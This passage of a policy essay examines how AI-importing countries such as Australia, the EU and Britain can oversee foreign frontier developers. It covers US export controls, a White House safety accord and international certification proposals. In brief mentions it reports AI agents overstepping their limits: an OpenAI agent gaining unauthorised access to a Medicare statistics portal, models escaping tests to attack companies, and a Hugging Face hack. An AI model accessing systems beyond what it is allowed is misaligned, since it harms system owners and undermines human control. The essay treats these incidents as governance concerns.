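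European law did not help either, because the AI Act lets the European Commission order a model off the European market but not order a developer to supply one. The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said Europe was an economic opportunity rather than a security risk (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI after US blocks Anthropic models*).

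Politicians across Europe responded by demanding more independence in AI. *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) reports that they included the French rivals Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella, and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands. French leaders wanted their government to give more support to Mistral, a French developer. That could help in future, but in June Mistral had nothing that could replace Mythos 5.

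Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, pointed out that the US government was loosening controls on sales of advanced chips to China while denying its closest allies access to an American model (Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*). Allies that had assumed good relations would protect their access had reason to doubt it.

### Relying on American oversight

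Most countries will never have testers like AISI's or a market the size of the EU's. They might reasonably leave supervising American developers to the US government, which has legal power over those companies and employs experts who can test their models.

For some dangers this works quite well. Developers usually offer the same model with the same safeguards everywhere, so the classifier that Anthropic trained to satisfy the Commerce Department also made Fable 5 harder to misuse in Kenya and Peru. A model that breaks out of a test in California can attack an American company as easily as a French one, so the US government has its own reasons to prevent such escapes.

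The US government tests models mainly for risks to American national security. It has little reason to check whether a model discriminates against Portuguese job applicants or handles Italians' personal data lawfully. Foreign regulators will still have to deal with these problems, usually through the companies that use the model in their countries.

Foreign governments also cannot see much of what the US government does. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary reviews in which federal officials can spend up to a month before release checking the most advanced models for national security risks (Newsday). The government completed the review framework by 1 August, but Semafor reported that the White House would not say whether it would publish it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was still asking for its release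 on 9 September. Without the framework, a foreign government cannot know what a model had to do to pass, or whether its developer took part.

Britain used to have better access to American frontier models than most countries. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic released the model in September without first giving it to AISI, although it had given similar American organisations access. It was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of testing before release. Anthropic did not explain why, and British officials worried that American developers were becoming more protectionist. But OpenAI had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra only a week earlier.

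#### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump signed an accord on AI safety with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The companies made voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Axios summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

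The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed some with a White House task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to check that its models are safe |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say publicly how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
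| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. If the controls work, they would help prevent incidents like the Hugging Face hack, which would benefit people outside the United States as much as Americans.

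The commitments are modest, though. A company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract on 31 December, because the accord sets no date for the auditor to finish. The companies set their own minimum standards, and the board review is only an aim. Courts could not punish a company for missing the accord's deadlines, even if it missed all of them.

US agencies have compulsory powers. The Federal Trade Commission used its own to question OpenAI and Anthropic in October, and the June order was also compulsory. But the US government decides when to use these powers, which is a problem for other countries. It can leave developers to check themselves or cut off a model that is widely used abroad, and foreign governments have no right to be consulted about either decision.

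A country that relies on American oversight should therefore at least ask for audit reports and test results, for example by making them a condition of government contracts. A small country acting alone might not get them from a developer, but several buying together would have a better chance. The accord covers only American companies, so it offers no assurance about models from China.

### China's possible limits on foreign access

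Chinese models may not be a dependable alternative. In July 2026, Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had spent a month talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to the country's best models. The talks covered models the companies had not yet released, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026).

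The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reports that Chinese officials wanted to protect national security and keep control of advanced technology, and that American models such as Mythos had increased their concern. Their talks on limiting access also covered tougher penalties for stealing AI technology.

The US order cut off Anthropic's foreign customers overnight. China could cut off foreign customers of an online service just as quickly, but most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights. A new Chinese rule could stop them from publishing their next models, but a Brazilian bank already running Qwen on its own computers would keep its copy.

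By the autumn, the reported talks had not stopped Chinese developers from publishing strong models. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights later in July, and Zhipu followed with GLM-5.3. China may have decided against limits, or may plan to apply them only to more capable models. Its developers also have a commercial reason to resist limits, since many of them won foreign users by releasing free weights.

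## Australia and other countries that import their AI

Australia depends on AI models from American companies, and its government has changed its mind twice about regulating those companies. It proposed binding rules for developers of general-purpose models in September 2024 and dropped them in December 2025. In November 2026, after an OpenAI agent got into a government health website, the government announced new rules, which Parliament has not yet passed.

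Like Australia, most countries have no frontier developer, and few can offer developers as many customers as the EU or China can. These countries can regulate the local businesses that use foreign models, bargain for access to the models, or join other countries in pressuring developers.

### The 2024 proposal

*Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), a consultation paper from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, set out the first plan. It proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI, including testing, record-keeping and human oversight.

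For most AI, the risk would depend on how it is used. Software that decides which job applicants are suitable would count as high-risk, but software that fills in payroll forms from timesheets probably would not. An organisation would have to consider how, and how severely, its system might affect people's rights, health and legal position.

This test works only if somebody knows what the system is for. A company that sells rostering software can check whether it treats parents unfairly, but the developer of the general-purpose model inside the software may not know the model is being used for rosters. The department therefore proposed a separate category for advanced general-purpose models, whose uses and risks nobody can fully foresee. It argued that by the time a particular harm became foreseeable, it might be too late to prevent.

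The department was less clear about which models belonged in the category. It said the category was for "advanced, highly-capable" models, but then proposed applying the guardrails to all general-purpose models. Its definition covered any model that people could use or adapt for a variety of purposes, however poorly the model performed, so even a weak model such as LLaMA-7B would have qualified.

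In one consultation question, the government asked how to identify the high-risk models. It could judge them by the same principles as other AI, take advice from a scientific panel, or set a threshold for training compute, such as the 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU's AI Act or the 10²⁶ FLOP in the US executive order then in force.

The department wanted to keep its rules similar to other countries' because most highly capable models come from abroad. A developer has little reason to do extra paperwork for a market of Australia's size. But copying other countries is difficult when they disagree, and President Trump revoked the American order four months later.

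#### Reaching foreign developers

The developer of a general-purpose model would have had to test it for dangerous capabilities, disclose its data sources and deal with the risks of every foreseeable use by its customers. Developers of the largest models with potentially dangerous capabilities would also have had to tell the Australian government about their training runs. Before a high-risk system went on sale, the developer, an outside assessor or a regulator would have had to certify that it complied, but the department had not decided which.

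Whether any of this would bind a company such as OpenAI depended on which kind of law Parliament passed:

| Option | Who would enforce the guardrails | Could it bind model developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Amend existing laws one by one | Existing regulators | Only where their laws already allow it |
| Pass a framework law with common definitions, then amend existing laws | Existing regulators | Only where their laws already allow it |
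| Pass an AI Act | An independent AI regulator | Yes |

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources explained that many Australian laws put duties on businesses that use AI rather than those that develop it. Only an AI Act would create new powers over developers before their models went on sale.

An Act would still have needed rules for companies abroad. The department proposed duties for those "developing and deploying AI in Australia", but none of its three options required a local representative or provided a way to collect fines from a company without Australian assets. Parliament could have followed the EU and covered anyone who supplied a model to Australians. The duty to disclose training runs would have been harder to enforce, because a company in Texas might finish training a model before deciding whether to sell it in Australia.

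### Why the government dropped it

In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government abandoned the mandatory guardrails. It said it would rely on Australia's existing laws, most of which are not specific to AI, and leave each regulator to deal with AI in its own field. It wanted to attract investment and get more businesses to use AI.

The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, had recommended in August 2025 that ministers pause work on the guardrails until they had reviewed the gaps in existing law. It regarded AI-specific rules as a last resort and worried that poorly designed ones would hold back a technology that might add more than A$116 billion to the economy over a decade.

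This argument is reasonable for uses of AI. Australia already has laws against discrimination, and an employer that unfairly rejects women can break them whether or not it uses a chatbot. The argument is weaker for developers, because the government's own department had found that existing laws often do not reach them.

Some existing rules apply further up the supply chain. Since December 2024, an online safety standard has placed duties on sites that distribute open-source models and on the riskiest services that generate content. The duties concern illegal and restricted material, such as child sexual abuse images and terrorist propaganda, so they do little to reduce the risk from a model that is good at hacking.

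### What replaced it

The government announced an AI Safety Institute shortly before the plan. Merchant puts its budget at A$7.5 million a year, compared with A$132 million for Britain's AISI and A$11 million for Canada's institute. On that budget, the institute can't test every important model thoroughly, so it will have to choose a few questions or rely on other countries' results.

Australia also signed memoranda of understanding with two American companies. The one with Anthropic covers cooperation on safety, sharing economic data and forecasting what infrastructure AI will need. The one with Microsoft covers investment in cloud computing and AI, and commits the company to the government's expectations for data centres. Such memoranda are usually not legally binding.

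In July 2026, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, set up an Office of AI in his own department and announced mandatory standards, initially for large data centres. The centres would have to put as much power into the grid as they used and meet requirements on water, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026). The government was not yet willing to impose binding rules on AI models.

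#### The Medicare incident

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that AI companies would have to follow "mandatory" safeguards when operating in Australia. So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, describes the policy as a response to the June incident. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) reports that the plan includes a new safety regulator, compulsory reporting of security breaches and independent checks of frontier models.

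Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, counts six obligations and says the government expects to legislate in early 2027. Frontier developers therefore had no new legal duties in Australia at the start of December 2026. The government has not yet specified the penalties.

The plan is narrower than the 2024 proposal because it targets frontier companies rather than every high-risk use of AI. It also addresses the Medicare incident better, because Australia could order its own officials to secure the portal, but only OpenAI could change how it tested and contained its agents.

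The law's reach will depend largely on what "operating in Australia" means. An agent can attack an Australian website from a computer in California, whether or not its developer sells anything in Australia. OpenAI has business there, including a A$7 billion partnership with the data-centre company NEXTDC, so the new regulator would have some leverage over it. A developer with no Australian customers or partners could more easily ignore the law.

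### Regulating the businesses that use foreign models

An importing country can always regulate its own businesses. From 10 December 2026, for example, Australian privacy law will require organisations to explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in automated decisions that significantly affect people. A bank in Sydney will have to comply wherever its model was developed.

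Hacker and colleagues think such rules can also influence developers indirectly. Building a product on a foreign model is not much harder than building ordinary software, so they expect many companies to do it and no small group to dominate. Regulating these companies would be easier than supervising a few technology giants, because the regulator would face less organised opposition and lose fewer of its experts to better-paid jobs in the industry. Companies that obeyed the law would also want it enforced against competitors that did not, and could sue those competitors if the law allowed it.

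These companies would then have a reason to want rules for developers too. If a court can hold an insurer liable for its claims assistant, the insurer will want a well-tested model and a developer that shares the liability. It may demand both in its contract or ask the government to require them.

Contracts are the less promising way to do this, because a small business such as a dental practice has little bargaining power. Liability might also lead a business to buy insurance or switch off the AI feature, neither of which would improve the model. And some businesses care more about price, as the popularity of cheap Chinese models in the United States shows.

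The market may also be more concentrated than Hacker and colleagues expect. Merchant notes that GovAI, the AI platform for Australian government agencies, runs on cloud services from Amazon and Microsoft. If most businesses get their AI through a few such companies, the regulator will face the powerful opponents that this approach was supposed to avoid. Hacker and colleagues acknowledge this danger and say that governments should prioritize preventing concentration.

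The Australian government may be better able than small businesses to put pressure on developers through its purchases, because developers can less easily dismiss it as a customer. Agencies could refuse to buy a model unless its developer shared safety tests and promised to report serious incidents. This would not need a new law.

Even strict rules for deployers would not have helped in the Medicare incident unless an Australian business had deployed the agent. Hacker and colleagues acknowledge that deployers cannot deal with every risk from general-purpose models.

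### Bargaining for access

Merchant is more worried about losing access to American models than about their dangers. She thinks Australia should want the same models that Americans can use, without extra restrictions, and enough American-run computing power inside Australia for sensitive work. She calls this "managed dependence".

She begins with the cost of the alternative, building AI domestically. One Australian proposal would spend up to A$5 billion over five years on government-owned "AI factories", but she cites an estimate that developing frontier models costs around US$500 billion. France and Canada have backed their own developers, Mistral and Cohere, but both companies are falling further behind the frontier. A country that built its own data centres would still need American-designed chips.

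She proposes three sets of negotiations:

| Negotiating partner | What Australia should ask for | Position in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US government | Exemption from export controls on frontier models | The two governments had agreed to develop a technology deal |
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Full access for government, and equal treatment of Australian customers on timing and price | A memorandum with Anthropic, mainly about safety and data |
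| American cloud companies | Guaranteed capacity, continuity and prices for sensitive uses | A memorandum with Microsoft, without these guarantees |

Australia would need to offer something in return. It could supply processed minerals that chipmakers need, such as gallium, 98% of which comes from China. It could provide land and electricity for data centres to train American models, since connecting a new data centre to the grid in Virginia can take four to seven years. Its intelligence agencies could also help test models for threats to national security.

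Merchant concedes that none of these assets gives Australia enough leverage yet. Other countries have land too, and the American cloud companies have announced about twice as much investment in India as in Australia.

She also rules out threatening to withhold anything, because Australia's value to the US depends on trust. This leaves Australia in a weak position if the US breaks its promises. Merchant answers that the two countries would become so dependent on each other that cutting Australia off would hurt the US too, particularly if American companies had trained models and installed expensive hardware there.

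The US order of June 2026 is a hard test for this theory. Britain is as close a US ally as Australia and had memoranda with all three leading developers, but it still lost access to Anthropic's best models. Only an agreement with the US government could have protected that access.

Merchant cites AUKUS, the defence pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, as a precedent for such an agreement. Under AUKUS, the American government accepted that Australia's export controls were comparable to its own and allowed much defence trade without licences. Australia could ask for similar treatment for AI models. But the US has suspended its technology deal with Britain over unrelated trade issues, so even an American promise might not last.

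Access would not make the models safer either. Australia could receive every new model on the day Americans did and still have no right to see the test results. It might even regulate less, for fear of annoying the companies and the US government it depended on.

The two aims can conflict, as in Merchant's plan for the Safety Institute. She wants it to focus on national security, where the US would value its help most. This might improve Australia's bargaining position, but the institute would have little time to test whether models discriminate against Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, one of the concerns behind the 2024 proposal.

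Bargaining and regulation could still support each other. Merchant wants Australia to approve data centres only in return for access to computing power. Australia could also make approval conditional on safety reports from the companies that will run their models in those data centres.

### Setting standards together

Hacker and colleagues suggest that importing countries cooperate through international standards bodies. Many of these bodies give each national member one vote, so a small country can have more influence there than by passing its own law. The EU's AI Act gives the standards some force, because a company that follows approved ones can be presumed to comply with the Act. A developer that wants to sell in Germany might therefore adopt a standard that Kenya and Singapore helped to write.

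Technical standards take years to write, however, and frontier models change every few months. Large companies can also afford to send more experts to standards committees than most governments. Outside the EU, developers can ignore a standard unless a law or customer requires it.

#### Certifying whole countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a stronger system, which would use trade to make governments regulate their own developers. It would work roughly as follows:

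1. Governments agree on minimum standards for civilian AI. Military AI is outside the scheme.
2. Each country puts the standards into its own law and enforces them against the companies on its territory.
3. A new International AI Organization checks each country's laws and how well it enforces them. It certifies the country as a whole, not individual companies or models.
4. Certified countries ban imports of products that contain AI from an uncertified country or depend on such AI in their supply chain.
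5. They can also stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to uncertified countries.
6. Applying these trade restrictions can itself be a condition of certification, so a country that kept trading with an uncertified one could lose its own certificate.

Suppose a country has good AI laws but its regulator never inspects anybody. The country would lose its certificate, and its developers could no longer sell models to certified countries. Carmakers elsewhere could not sell cars to certified countries either if the cars' voice assistants used one of those models. The developers would have a commercial reason to want stricter enforcement at home.

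Enforcement by the developer's own government would appeal to an importing country because American officials with a warrant, for example, can search an office in San Francisco, which Australian officials can't do. The home government's inspections could also cover internal tests, over which the importing country may have no legal power.

The proposal borrows from existing systems. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well countries supervise aviation, and the US restricts new flights by airlines from countries that fall short. The Financial Action Task Force publicly lists countries with weak controls on money laundering, which makes foreign banks wary of dealing with them.

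AI would be harder to control in this way than aircraft. A customs officer cannot see which model is inside an accounting program, and companies do not always disclose it, as Cursor's Composer 2 showed. Anyone can also download an open-weight model from an uncertified country without it passing through customs.

The bigger problem is that the United States might refuse to join. The certified countries would then have to give up nearly all the best models or make an exception that undermined the scheme. Travellers can easily replace an airline from a country with poor safety oversight, but a hospital that relies on GPT or Claude might have no equally good alternative.

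Importing countries control some things that developers need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines used to print the most advanced chips, so an export ban that the Netherlands joined could do real damage. But a ban against the United States would start a serious trade dispute, and no government has proposed one.

### The Finnish and Norwegian initiative

On 21 September 2026, Finland and Norway launched a much milder proposal during the UN General Assembly. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It also asks governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.

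It also calls on UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that would set standards, make verification possible and bring governments together when models cross certain capability thresholds. The text does not specify what those thresholds would be, whether inspectors could enter a developer's offices, or what would happen to a country that refused to take part. Unlike Trager and colleagues' scheme, it contains no trade restrictions.

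The first signatories were the president of the European Commission and leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reported that the number of countries had risen to 21 by the next day, and Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) reported 26 on 25 September. Neither the United States nor China had signed.

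Hallas (2026), in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*, notes that the coalition's call echoes a proposal for a global AI body by Anthropic, an important developer.

#### Why the United States objects

The Trump administration had rejected global governance of AI before the call appeared. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports a speech on 25 June by Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, who said governments should see AI mainly as an opportunity and not as something to restrict. He also criticised countries that want to build every part of the technology themselves and urged them to seek "innovation sovereignty" through partnerships with other free-market economies.

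Helberg's criticism of self-sufficiency is similar to Merchant's, but it does not apply to the Finnish and Norwegian proposal, which is for testing and verification, not for countries to build their own models. His advice to rely on partnerships was also badly timed, because the US was still blocking most foreigners from using Anthropic's best models when he gave the speech.

President Trump took a similar position in September, saying he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Gold, 2026, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*). The United States also has more to lose than the signatories because most frontier developers are American. Inspectors from an international body would spend much of their time in American companies, and the US would have to share control over an industry it leads.

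China seems more open to the idea. *Are global controls needed for AI?* (Irish Times, 2026) reports that China does not oppose international oversight within the UN. The United States may not be completely opposed, since *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two governments had just held talks about AI. An agreement between them could reduce some of the most serious dangers, but it might leave countries such as Australia with no say in the terms.

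#### What the signatories can do without the US

An international body could not verify what happens inside American companies unless the companies or the US government consented, but the signatories can make it easier for developers to cooperate. If Australia, Canada and the EU required the same incident report, a developer could write it once and send it to all of them. The signatories could also make the same safety tests a condition of government contracts, which would give countries such as Kenya and Iceland more influence than they have alone.

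Teige (2026) reports in *Finland’s AI Safety Push* that Finland, other governments and several large AI companies jointly pledged in Paris on 9 November to check leading models for dangerous abilities and to alert one another when something serious goes wrong. Three days later, Britain and Norway agreed to work more closely on AI security and international governance, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

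Norway also plans to make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027 (Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026)). If Australia's new law passes that year, the group could use it as a starting point. Australia will have to decide what developers must report and who counts as an independent evaluator, and the other signatories could adopt the same rules.
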